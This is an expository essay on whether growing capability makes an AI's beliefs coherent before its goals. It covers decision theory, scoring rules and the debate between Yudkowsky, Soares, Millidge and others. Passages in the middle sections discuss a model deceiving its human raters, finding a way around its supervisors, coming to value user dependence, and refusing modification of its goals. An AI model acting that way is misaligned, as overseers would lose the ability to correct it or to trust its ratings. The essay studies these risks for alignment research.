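# Whether growing capability makes an AI's beliefs consistent before its goals

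## What it means for beliefs or goals to be incoherent

One argument in AI safety holds that growing capability makes an AI system's beliefs consistent before its goals, because contact with reality corrects inconsistent beliefs while nothing outside the system corrects inconsistent goals. A rival view holds that a capable system will make its goals consistent too, by reflecting on them and modifying itself.

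In this debate, a belief is a state that represents how the world is and guides a system's predictions and choices. A goal is a state that ranks outcomes and steers the system's choices toward some of them. Researchers can't observe this ranking directly, so they measure goals through preferences, which rank one outcome against another. Capability is how well the system performs across tasks. Philosophers mostly write "desire" where AI researchers write "goal", but the difference matters little here.

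### Direction of fit

In 1957 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list has butter on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If he buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the record, and the detective fixes it by changing his own list, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit". A belief is at fault if it doesn't match the world, but an unmet goal may have nothing wrong with it and the agent just has something left to do.

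Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) defends the view that an agent acts from a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. In 1994 he restated direction of fit as a claim about how beliefs and desires behave. If someone believes there is coffee in the pot and then sees that the pot is empty, the belief tends to disappear, while a desire for coffee in the pot tends to persist and disposes the person to make some.

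Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, found exceptions for both belief and desire. An experienced driver on a hot road sees what looks like a puddle but still believes the road is dry. A fair-weather fan stops wanting her team to win once it starts losing. Smith could reply that a perception displaces a belief only when the person takes the perception to be accurate. But taking it to be accurate is itself a belief, so the account would be using belief to explain belief.

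This is a good objection to direction of fit as a definition, but it does not remove the difference in standards. Sobel and Copp themselves agree that belief is judged by norms of evidence and desire by norms of practical reason. The argument about AI also depends on the causal claim that some process removes faulty beliefs, which a difference in standards does not establish.

### Coherent beliefs

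Beliefs come in degrees, which philosophers write as numbers from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A set of beliefs is usually called coherent when these numbers obey the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the rules for a finite list of possibilities of which exactly one is true: no possibility has a negative number, the numbers sum to 1, and the degree of belief in any claim equals the sum of the numbers for the possibilities in which that claim is true.

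In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism*, someone breaks the last of these rules by being more confident that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number. Six is even, so their confidence in "even" should be at least as high as their confidence in "six". A person with a degree of belief of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial is also incoherent, because the two sum to 1.05 instead of 1. That person would accept a pair of bets that together lose money whatever happens (a Dutch book).

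Most philosophers in this tradition add a rule for change over time. On learning some evidence E, and nothing more, a person's new degree of belief in a hypothesis H should be

P(H and E) / P(E),

where P stands for the degrees of belief held beforehand. In effect, the possibilities that E rules out drop to zero and the rest scale up by a common factor. Someone who was twice as confident in one surviving possibility as in another stays twice as confident. Whether coherence requires anything beyond these rules is a matter of dispute. Some philosophers would also forbid complete certainty about any claim that could have turned out otherwise.

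### Coherent goals

The standard test for coherent goals is whether the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete when, for any two outcomes, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. They are transitive when an agent that ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, also ranks C at least as high as A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the theorem that, for a finite set of outcomes, preferences meet both conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when the agent ranks B at least as high as A.

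An example from the same entry, with scores added, shows a breach. A buyer compares three cars two at a time, judging each pair by the feature that stands out most.

| Car | Speed | Safety | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 6 |

The buyer goes by whichever quality stands out in each comparison, preferring B to A for speed, C to B for safety, and A to C for beauty. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would need u(B) > u(A), u(C) > u(B) and u(A) > u(C), which would make u(A) greater than itself. A dealer could also charge the buyer for a series of trades that ends with the item the buyer started with, which economists call a money pump.

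Utilities of this kind only rank outcomes. To rank gambles, an agent also needs to know how strongly it prefers one outcome to another. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern added conditions on preferences over lotteries, and showed that an agent who meets them all acts as if it maximizes expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. Suppose someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

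Completeness is harder to defend as a requirement of rationality than transitivity. It is far from obvious that a rational agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Having no view on that is different from having contradictory views, and most decision theorists ask only that an agent could fill the gaps without breaking transitivity. If preferences are defined as choices, completeness holds automatically, because a forced choice always produces an answer. Many tests of language models force a choice between two options, so a model's preferences will look complete whether or not it has a settled ranking.

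### Coherence without correctness

A set of beliefs or a set of goals is coherent when its members agree with one another. Beliefs are correct when they agree with the world, and goals are correct when they agree with what the designers or other people intended. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, coherence does roughly the same job for degrees of belief as consistency does for ordinary beliefs, but degrees of belief still lack a counterpart of truth. Beliefs that most people would call crazy can therefore be coherent.

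Coherent beliefs can be false. A dogmatist who is certain that the Earth is flat gives the claim probability 1 and its denial 0, and he regards every satellite photograph as a forgery. The updating rule cannot correct him. When P(H) is 1, P(H and E) equals P(E) for any evidence E he thought possible, so their quotient, P(H given E), is also 1. Even without such certainty, much depends on a person's starting beliefs. After seeing a hundred black ravens, one coherent person may become more confident that the next raven will be black and another less.

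A weather forecaster's beliefs can be incoherent but still useful. At a time of year when it rains on 70 percent of days, she might give rain a 72 percent chance and a dry day 31 percent. Her probabilities are incoherent because they sum to 103 percent, but they are close enough to the actual frequencies to help people plan.

Goals can likewise be coherent without being what the designers intended. A hospital scheduling system meant to get patients treated promptly could rank outcomes only by the length of the waiting list, always preferring a shorter one. That ranking is complete and transitive, but it puts removing patients from the list without treating them above treating them slowly.

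A scheduler can also have decent aims that conflict. Suppose it puts patient A before B because A's case is more urgent, B before C because B has waited longer, and C before A because C has travelled further. A doctor might defend each judgment, but together they do not determine who goes first. Reversing any one of them removes the cycle, but each reversal puts a different patient first. Coherence alone does not settle which one to reverse. The scheduler could even become coherent by getting worse, for instance by ranking patients only by distance travelled.

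A forecast that AI systems will become more coherent therefore does not imply that they will come to want what people want them to want. Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that trusting another agent requires its values to be coherent as well as reasonable, because individually decent choices give little guidance about the next one if nothing connects them.

### What can pass for incoherence

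Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may give different answers to the same question. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat each answer as a noisy reading of an underlying degree of belief, much as a bathroom scale can give different readings of the same weight. Incoherence, as defined above, is the conflict that remains after this noise is averaged out. Some AI researchers instead use "incoherence" to mean the share of a model's total error that comes from the variation itself. "Error incoherence" is a clearer name for that share.

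Ajavi and colleagues found that models' preferences were inconsistent, and had to rule out noise as the cause. They put each choice to a model 20 times. The models mostly chose the same way nearly every time, yet these firm choices were still inconsistent with one another. The inconsistencies also clustered in topics such as religion and personal freedom, whereas they argue that random noise would have spread evenly. The firmness of the choices is stronger evidence than the clustering, because noise can also cluster where the options are close in value.

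Goals may also depend on context in a stable way. A scheduler that puts urgency first in the emergency ward and waiting time first in the outpatient clinic is following a single policy. The philosopher John Broome would say something similar about the car buyer. If the comparison really changes what a car offers the buyer, the description of the option should include that change, and the buyer's preferences no longer form a cycle. But unlimited redescription could remove any cycle, so this argument is convincing only where the agent has some reason to care about the difference.

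Smolin and Wilder's prompts show how hard it can be to tell inconsistency from a dislike of risk. They put one decision to models in three ways. They told the model to act if the probability of an event exceeded one third, said that missing the event was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it does not. The bet breaks even when 2p = 1 − p, which is also at one third, so all three are the same decision for an agent that maximizes expected value. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described a bet. This looks like inconsistency, but dislike of risk could also explain it, and Smolin and Wilder do not call it irrational.

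Having many goals is not a sign of incoherence either, as long as the trade-offs between them are fixed. With equal weights on speed, safety and beauty, cars A, B and C in the table score 20, 18 and 19, so the ranking is A, C, B. Doubling the weight on speed puts B first. Both sets of weights give a transitive ranking, and the buyer's preferences form a cycle only because the weights change with each comparison. As Sobel and Copp point out, people often live with desires they know conflict, and neither desire has to displace the other.

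### "Belief" and "goal" as summaries of behaviour

Whether language models have beliefs in the way people do is unsettled, but researchers can study the models' coherence without an answer. They can borrow from interpretationism, the position of Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes it as the view that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways that make sense as rational given those beliefs and desires. Researchers can use this as a working test without accepting it as a theory of mind. "Belief" and "goal" then summarise a model's behaviour, and are useful to the extent that they predict what the model will do next.

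Smolin and Wilder turned the test into a procedure. They gave a model a case, such as a patient's record, with an unknown fact attached: does the patient have chronic kidney disease? They then put 16 different prompts to the model about that case, some asking for a probability and some for a decision. From part of the answers they inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, the supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For yes-or-no decisions the formula was

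logit Pr(act) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where the logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). The restriction on β means that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. If a model's answers hang together, one number predicts them well, and if they do not, no number will. A sceptic could accept every such result and still deny that the model believes anything, as Smolin and Wilder readily grant.

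A good fit to past choices is weak evidence that a model's goals are coherent. Ajavi and colleagues cite the philosophical objection that a utility function can be fitted to almost any fixed set of choices. Their own test uses new cases. A model that prefers A to B should, except in unusual cases, also prefer A+ to B, where A+ is an improved version of A with more of whatever made A attractive. If the model prefers A+ to A and A to B, but B to A+, its preferences form a cycle.

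If attributing beliefs to a system means finding its behaviour largely rational, then a system with no coherence at all would have no beliefs to be incoherent. On this view, incoherence must be a matter of degree and consist of conflicts within mostly orderly behaviour.

It can also be unclear whether a conflict lies in the beliefs or in the goals. On David Lewis's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, an observer infers both at once by looking for the probabilities and utilities that together make the best sense of what the agent does. A model that declines to test a patient may assign the disease a low probability, or may give little weight to missing it. Stating in the prompt how bad each outcome would be helps to separate the two explanations, as long as the model adopts those values.

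Finally, whether an AI's beliefs are incoherent depends on whether they belong to the model or to a single conversation. One set of trained weights can run in many conversations at once. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and then asked for probabilities, about half of the variation in the answers depended on which passage of reasoning preceded them. Answers from two conversations with one model can therefore contradict each other even when the answers within each conversation are consistent.

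## The argument that reality corrects beliefs but not goals

The best-known version of the argument is item 21 of *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Item 21 is mainly about training. Developers score a model's outputs with a loss function, which gives worse outputs a higher number, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the model's weights step by step to lower that number. Yudkowsky thinks this works for beliefs because a question about what the world is like has something close to a single answer. If a model has a wrong belief, its predictions fail, or in his words "reality hits back", and gradient descent corrects the belief. Training also corrects faulty ways of forming beliefs, because they too lead to failed predictions.

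He thinks goals are different because a choice of utility function has "unbounded degrees of freedom". Many goals would produce the same good behaviour on the training cases but different behaviour elsewhere, and nothing in the world penalizes a model for having one instead of another. He concludes that a system's capabilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment, meaning its pursuit of what its designers intended.

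Yudkowsky (2016) had drawn the same contrast six years earlier in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*. He listed faults he expected to disappear without special effort as an AI improved itself, such as trouble understanding general relativity or losing to people at poker. But an AI that wanted paperclips instead of human flourishing would go on wanting them, because a better understanding of the world gives it no reason to stop.

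The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, applies the argument to the AI's own reasoning on a page titled *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that keeps making confident but wrong predictions about biology experiments. Accurate predictions would help it reach almost any goal, so it has a reason to fix whatever causes the errors. They also imagine an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. When it examines this goal, it sees that wanting such cheesecakes leads to more of them, which is what it wants. A person might call both AIs defective, but only the bad predictor is defective by its own standard. Such an AI could go on correcting its beliefs after training had ended, but would still leave its goal alone.

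### The premises

Put together, these statements give an argument with four premises:

1. False beliefs cause failures at almost any task.
2. Those failures reach the process that forms the beliefs, whether that is training or the system's own reasoning.
3. A goal that is wrong by the designers' standard causes no failure by the agent's own standard.
4. Training checks goals only on the cases it samples.

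If all four are true, false beliefs should become rarer as capability grows, while wrong goals could survive any amount of growth.

The first premise is plausible because nearly any training material tests a model's beliefs about the world. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, gives the example of a developer who means to train a model on weather data but uses Spanish Wikipedia by mistake. The model still learns something, though less about the weather than the developer hoped. Even a model that cheats on its tasks may have to become cleverer to fool a good checking system.

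Some beliefs still escape correction. Yudkowsky noted in 2016 that an agent may also want to keep its priors, the degrees of belief it holds before seeing any evidence. An agent that reasons from a prior will by default want its successors to reason from it too. A dogmatist who is certain that the Earth is flat is an extreme case. Gradient descent alters a model's weights whether or not the model would approve, so training can change a bad prior that the agent itself would keep. But this happens only if the prior leads to bad predictions on the training data.

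To show how failures can correct a false belief, the Goodfire essay describes a model that has wrongly learned that answers to logarithm problems almost always begin with a 2. The model relies on this rule while writing code to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, and the simulation goes wrong. It traces the error to the logarithm and redoes the calculation without the rule. The trainers don't need to know about the rule, but the model must detect the failure, and its other faults must be small enough for it to identify the cause. A model that makes ten-year forecasts and never sees the outcomes can't correct its beliefs this way.

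In the essay's parallel case for goals, developers train a model to be nice, using data in which flattering the rater sometimes scores better. The model comes to value both seeming nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. If it later notices the second desire, it can judge that desire only by its current desires. It might drop the flattery, but it might also drop the niceness or merge the two into a new trait. No failed simulation would show it which choice its trainers would have wanted.

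This argument applies only to what a system wants for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that someone who learns that the shop has run out of orange juice loses a reason to go there but likes juice as much as before. Similarly, a hospital scheduler that favours short operations only because it believes they free up beds will stop favouring them once it learns that they don't. Correcting beliefs therefore removes the wrong goals that rested on mistakes about how to get something else.

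People do not clearly separate these two kinds of wanting. Someone who has driven to the same shop a hundred times may miss the drive after moving away. People who came to oppose slavery seem to have changed whom they cared about, not just what they thought was true. Yudkowsky and Soares take such cases as a sign that an AI's goals will be hard to predict. The cases also show that experience and argument can change what someone ultimately wants, which weakens the third premise as a rule about all minds. They do not show that such changes tend towards what a designer intended.

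*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) supports the premise that training checks goals only on the cases it samples. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents about a "model spec", a description of how the model should behave, and then gave them alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which spec the documents discussed, so the fine-tuning examples must have been compatible with more than one set of values. In this experiment the developers chose the spec, so a gap in the training cases need not leave a model's values to chance.

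Training samples only some facts too, but beliefs are supposed to differ from goals in the cases that training leaves out. Facts are connected, so a model that has learned some physics can work out more of it, and its mistakes tend to show up eventually in something it tries to do. In 2022, Soares compared capability to a well that systems slide into from many starting points, because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately. He sees a system's goals as a free parameter, with no comparable well to draw them towards the goals people prefer.

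Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence for this claim about goals is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, but people invented contraception. Critics answer that evolution could alter only the genes, which set up how a brain learns, and that each person then acquires values from their surroundings. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness to aim at. Gradient descent, by contrast, acts directly on the network that stores what a model has learned, and human values appear throughout a language model's training text. These large differences make evolution a poor guide to how often gradient descent will produce the wrong goals.

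The human case better illustrates what agents choose to correct. A pupil whose adrenaline spikes before a maths test tries to stay calm, because a reaction that once helped people escape tigers now gets in the way of something she wants. Soares observes that clever people are eager to have more accurate beliefs, but not to give up enjoying food and eat only what helps them reproduce.

### From wrong goals to inconsistent goals

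The four premises are about whether goals are correct, but a wrong goal can still be perfectly consistent, as the cheesecake AI's is. Yudkowsky assumes that goals will become consistent. Item 21 of *AGI Ruin* contrasts the single answer to questions about the world with the "multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints" open to a utility function. A fixpoint is a goal that an agent would choose to keep after thinking it over.

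Yudkowsky's 2016 entry illustrates the idea with Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. He foresees that he would then kill people, and he does not want that now. An AI that wants paperclips would refuse a pill that made it want something else, for the same reason. Both sets of goals are stable, and thinking harder gives neither agent a reason to adopt the other's. Yudkowsky worries that an AI could end up with any of a great many stable goals, most of them nothing like what its designers intended.

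The 2025 supplement also predicts that if AIs modify themselves for long enough, their core preferences will almost stop changing. So on the narrower question of whether goals become consistent, the argument's best-known defenders are closer to the rival view than to the claim that inconsistent goals persist.

For beliefs, it is a short step from correctness to coherence. Two true statements cannot contradict each other, so a process that replaced every false belief with a true one would remove the contradictions along the way. Goals would also become consistent if something drew them all towards a single consistent ranking, but according to the argument nothing outside the system does so. Any consistency among them would have to come from another source. To conclude that inconsistent goals persist as capability grows, one has to rule such sources out with a further premise:

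5. No process makes inconsistency among a system's goals costly.

Even if wrong goals cause no failure by the agent's own standard, inconsistent goals can. The cheesecake AI loses nothing it cares about, but the car buyer whose preferences form a cycle is open to a money pump, a series of paid trades that leaves him with the car he started with and less money. That is a loss by his own ranking, so he has a reason to change his preferences that the cheesecake AI lacks. Later sections examine how often real systems face such losses and whether anything else makes their goals more consistent.

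### Trainers are part of reality too

The main objection to the original argument is that an AI's reality includes the people who train it. When human raters mark down a cruel answer, the loss goes up just as it does after a wrong prediction, and gradient descent handles both the same way. If half of a model's training examples concern good conduct, bad conduct can raise its loss as much as ignorance does. The feedback can also become more detailed as the model improves. Once the model has learned not to lie, for example, trainers can teach it the difference between honesty and tactlessness.

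Defenders of the argument can accept all this and still doubt that the two kinds of feedback are equally good. Human raters make systematic errors, as *AGI Ruin* points out, and a model can earn a high rating by deceiving them, whereas a badly designed bridge will fall down however persuasive its designer is. The Goodfire essay adds that training may select against the intended goal. A model with something like human empathy might spend time wondering whether it should be solving ten million calculus problems at all. A model with a stranger goal that never distracts it from calculus would then score better. And if the trainers stop supervising a model, or it finds a way around them, any remaining mismatch between its goals and the intended ones tends to persist, while its false beliefs can still lead to failed predictions.

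How much this matters depends partly on how exact the match has to be. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith compares AIs with alien motivations to image classifiers. Classifiers make some mistakes that no person would make, but they can still be reliable enough to use, even on images unlike their training data. He thinks the same might be true of motivations. But he also thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to keep a smarter-than-human AI from seeking power.

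Beren Millidge takes the objection further. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), he argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, just as checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. A system's ability to tell good outcomes from bad ones should therefore generalize at least as well as its other abilities. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and do little harm, but no rule that simple is enough for acting effectively in an uncertain world. Above all, people write about their values constantly, so a model learns them with little extra training while it learns to predict text.

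Millidge also points to reward models, which score a system's outputs during training and are often very small, sometimes a single layer on top of a large model. That layer can be small because the model beneath it has already learned so much. Its size shows that developers can easily extract a judgment about values from a capable model, but not that a system trained on those judgments will share them. Another of his examples is that young children know what they want long before they can get it. But they may not want what their parents hoped they would.

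The usual reply to Millidge is that knowing what people value is different from valuing it. A con artist may understand exactly what his victims care about without caring about it himself. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable AI to understand fully what its makers wanted and still see no reason to want it. By the definitions used here, knowledge of human values is a belief about people. Training corrects it like any other belief, because a model that misjudges what people approve of will predict their writing badly. The original argument therefore also implies that capable models will learn human values from text, so the fact that they do is not evidence against it.

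Soares said in 2022 that he would not treat a model's skill at answering moral questions as much evidence either way. As an analogy, he wrote that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but an enhanced chimpanzee would be no more likely to give up its hunger and eat purely to spread its genes. Discounting moral answers as evidence makes his position hard to test, and he admitted that most of the early evidence he expected had already arrived without persuading sceptics. He added that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind.

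Millidge's caveats bring the two sides closer. He says he does not fully understand how to instil values in a system, as opposed to teaching it what they are. He also warns that a system trained hard against its reward model may find outputs that the reward model wrongly scores as good. Still, developers can use a model that knows what values are, even if they do not motivate it, to grade far more cases than human raters could. This would leave fewer of the gaps that the argument relies on. The two sides still disagree about whether this feedback shapes a system's goals in ungraded situations.

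In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly doubt that AIs will acquire preferences from whatever concepts their training text mentions. Experiments have given mixed results. Li and colleagues found that training on documents about a model's spec, followed by alignment fine-tuning, substantially reduced harmful behaviour when models acted as agents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared training on documents about aligned AI with training on documents about misaligned AI. The choice of documents affected behaviour in tests close to the training material but made little difference in more realistic chats and agent tasks, although OpenAI describes these results as early. Text about good values can influence how a model behaves, but neither experiment suggests that training on it is enough to make a model adopt those values.

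## How prediction error makes beliefs consistent

Any process that makes beliefs more accurate also tends to make them agree. Suppose a model puts the chance that a machine will fail this week at 30 percent, but its estimates of how likely each possible fault is, and how likely the machine is to fail with each one, imply 40 percent. If the true chance is 36 percent, the two figures are off by 6 and 4 points, which add up to the 10-point gap between them. The gap between two estimates of the same quantity can never exceed the sum of their errors, so training that brings both errors close to zero must also bring the gap close to zero. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) uses this inequality to flag unreliable answers, because a large gap means that at least one estimate is well off.

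### Proper scoring rules

A forecaster rarely learns the true chance of an event, only whether it happened. A scoring rule uses that outcome to assign the forecast a penalty. One common rule, squared error, counts the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then squares the difference between that number and the forecast.

Suppose someone gives an event a probability of 0.6 and also gives its opposite 0.6. If the event happens, the squared-error penalties are (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36, a total of 0.52. If it doesn't happen, the two penalties swap and the total is the same. Giving each a probability of 0.5 gives a total of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way, so it is a better forecast than 0.6 and 0.6, whatever the event is.

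A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect the lowest penalty only by reporting the probability they actually hold. Let s(1, x) be the penalty for announcing x when the event happens, and s(0, x) the penalty when it doesn't. Then for every probability p, the expected penalty

p · s(1, x) + (1 − p) · s(0, x)

must be lowest at x = p and nowhere else. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give an example. Someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 if she says so, and 0.2425 if she says 0.65. If the penalty is the plain distance instead of its square, honesty costs 0.48 and the exaggeration 0.47, so that rule is not proper. It doesn't penalize incoherence reliably either. Under plain distance, 0.6 and 0.6 costs 1.0 whatever happens, the same as 0.5 and 0.5, and no coherent pair of forecasts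 does better in both outcomes.

Predd and colleagues proved that the squared-error example generalizes. For any continuous proper scoring rule and any finite list of events, every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. No coherent set has such an alternative. Bruno de Finetti had proved this for squared error by 1974. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used a result of this kind to argue that coherence is a requirement on belief itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains that his argument appeals only to accuracy, which improves with higher confidence in a true claim or lower confidence in a false one. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) reports that later proofs by Pettigrew, Nielsen and Pruss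 also cover penalties that are not simple sums, but still require the scoring rule to be continuous.

For squared error, the proof is geometric. The forecasts for an event and its opposite are the coordinates of a point. The two possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts form the line segment between them. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off that line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either outcome is 0.52, which is the sum of 0.02 from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5) and 0.50 from there to the outcome. Moving the forecast to (0.5, 0.5) therefore reduces the squared error by 0.02 whichever outcome occurs. With more events, the coherent forecasts form a solid with flat faces, but any point outside it still has a nearest point on it, and that point is closer to every possible outcome.

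The theorem guarantees that an improvement exists, but the improvement may be tiny. Suppose it rains on 70 percent of days, and the weather forecaster gives a 72 percent chance of rain and a 31 percent chance of a dry day. Her average penalty is 0.4205, and changing her forecasts to 70 and 30 would lower it only to 0.42. A colleague who always says 50 and 50 is coherent but averages 0.50. Squared error therefore favours an accurate but slightly incoherent forecaster over a coherent one whose forecasts are uninformative, and the pressure to correct an inconsistency weakens as the inconsistency shrinks.

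Yes-or-no beliefs can be inconsistent and still score well for accuracy. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets and one winner, and each true belief earns 1 point while each false one loses 9. Someone who believes of each ticket that it will lose has inconsistent beliefs, because one ticket must win. But she always scores 99 − 9 = 90, while someone with no beliefs about the tickets scores 0. Dropping one of her beliefs would raise her score only if that ticket won. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry uses lotteries like this to show that the argument from accuracy can't establish that yes-or-no beliefs must be fully consistent. Language models mostly make plain statements, so a model could score well by asserting a hundred claims that can't all be true.

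### The Dutch book theorem

De Finetti also reached the same standard through betting. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) states his theorem that forecasts for a finite collection of events are coherent if and only if nobody can place bets against them that guarantee a profit. Someone who gives both an event and its opposite a probability of 0.6 should think 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and collects $1 either way.

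De Finetti defined coherence in two ways, as safety from bets that guarantee a loss and as safety from rival forecasts that score better whatever happens. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) describes the equivalence between the two. The betting version is a weaker explanation of what would make a real system coherent, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that an incoherent agent may never meet a clever bookmaker and can refuse to bet. It might also meet someone who takes the wrong side of the bets and gives it a sure gain. A penalty for inaccuracy requires only a record of what happened, not an opponent, and training applies billions of these penalties to a model.

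### How the penalty reaches a neural network

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its loss, a proper scoring rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The probabilities of all the candidate tokens sum to 1 because the last step of the calculation divides by a total. Any incoherence is therefore between predictions in different contexts, such as the answers to two related questions.

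*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes how a penalty on tokens could shape a model's confidence in whole answers. If a model gives its most likely answer to each question in some set 70 percent of the time, but those answers are right for only 60 percent of the questions, then making every wording of those answers a little less likely would lower the loss. Training should find this easy improvement, as long as the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give its most likely answer.

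Their tests on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters fit this account. Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, meaning that answers they gave with 70 percent confidence were right about 70 percent of the time. Calibration became unreliable when the models reasoned step by step before answering, and after they were trained to follow instructions.

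Calibration concerns how often a model is right at each level of confidence, so it doesn't guarantee that answers to different questions fit together. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that standard training gives little direct help with this, because it scores each output separately. If developers train a model to say that a company has closed its only factory, the model should also stop saying that the company makes its own parts there. But the loss on the sentence about the closure is the same whether it stops or not. Consistency can still emerge if the data follow regular patterns and cover enough cases, and if the model is flexible enough to learn the patterns. Pres and colleagues propose adding a term to the training objective,

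λ · E[φ],

where φ scores how well a group of answers fit together, E is the average over the model's possible answers, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, such as writing code that passes tests. This penalizes false beliefs that make the model fail, but the reward is often not a proper scoring rule. A model that earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one does best by always giving the answer it considers most likely, however unsure it is.

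Rewards can even favour incoherent probabilities. Suppose a patient has a 50 percent chance of having a disease, and training counts squared error three times as heavily when the patient turns out to be ill. The answer to "How likely is it that she is ill?" that minimises the expected penalty is then 0.75. If training weighs errors equally for the question "How likely is it that she is healthy?", the best answer is 0.5, and the two answers add up to 1.25 instead of 1. The philosopher Ben Levinstein made the general point that if the importance of being accurate depends on how things turn out, the penalty may no longer be proper and the accuracy argument for coherence fails.

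Evidence can also correct a model in the middle of a task, as when a failed bridge simulation leads it to discover a mistake about logarithms. This can correct false beliefs that training missed. But developers usually keep a model's weights fixed while people use it, so the correction lasts only as long as the conversation or any notes the model keeps.

### What success at many goals implies about beliefs

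*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about how accurate an agent's beliefs must be if it succeeds at many different tasks. (The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models*.) The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Each action in each state leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. The agent sees the current state completely and does not choose its actions at random.

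Its goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching the storeroom and then the workshop, or a choice between sequences, such as either repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. If so, someone who watches which actions the agent chooses for different goals can work out an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

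√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of depth 51 and about 0.05 for goals of depth 201, so making the goals roughly four times as deep halves the bound. As long as δ is below 1, the error goes to zero as the goals get deeper. Even an agent that fails often must therefore have an accurate model if it does comparatively well at very long tasks.

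The proof uses goals that work much like bets. Suppose a robot is told to push a sticky door 100 times and bring about one of two results: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. The robot must choose between them with its first action. If it aims for "more than k" when k is below about 30 and "at most k" otherwise, it is acting as if the door opens on about 30 percent of pushes. A robot with a badly wrong estimate would choose the less likely result too often to meet the required success rate.

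The result does not cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues showed that an agent can be optimal at such goals without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. The guarantee is also weak for rare events. With δ = 0.1 and a depth of 51, the error bound for a transition with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.007, so an agent's estimate could be several times too high and still fall within the bound.

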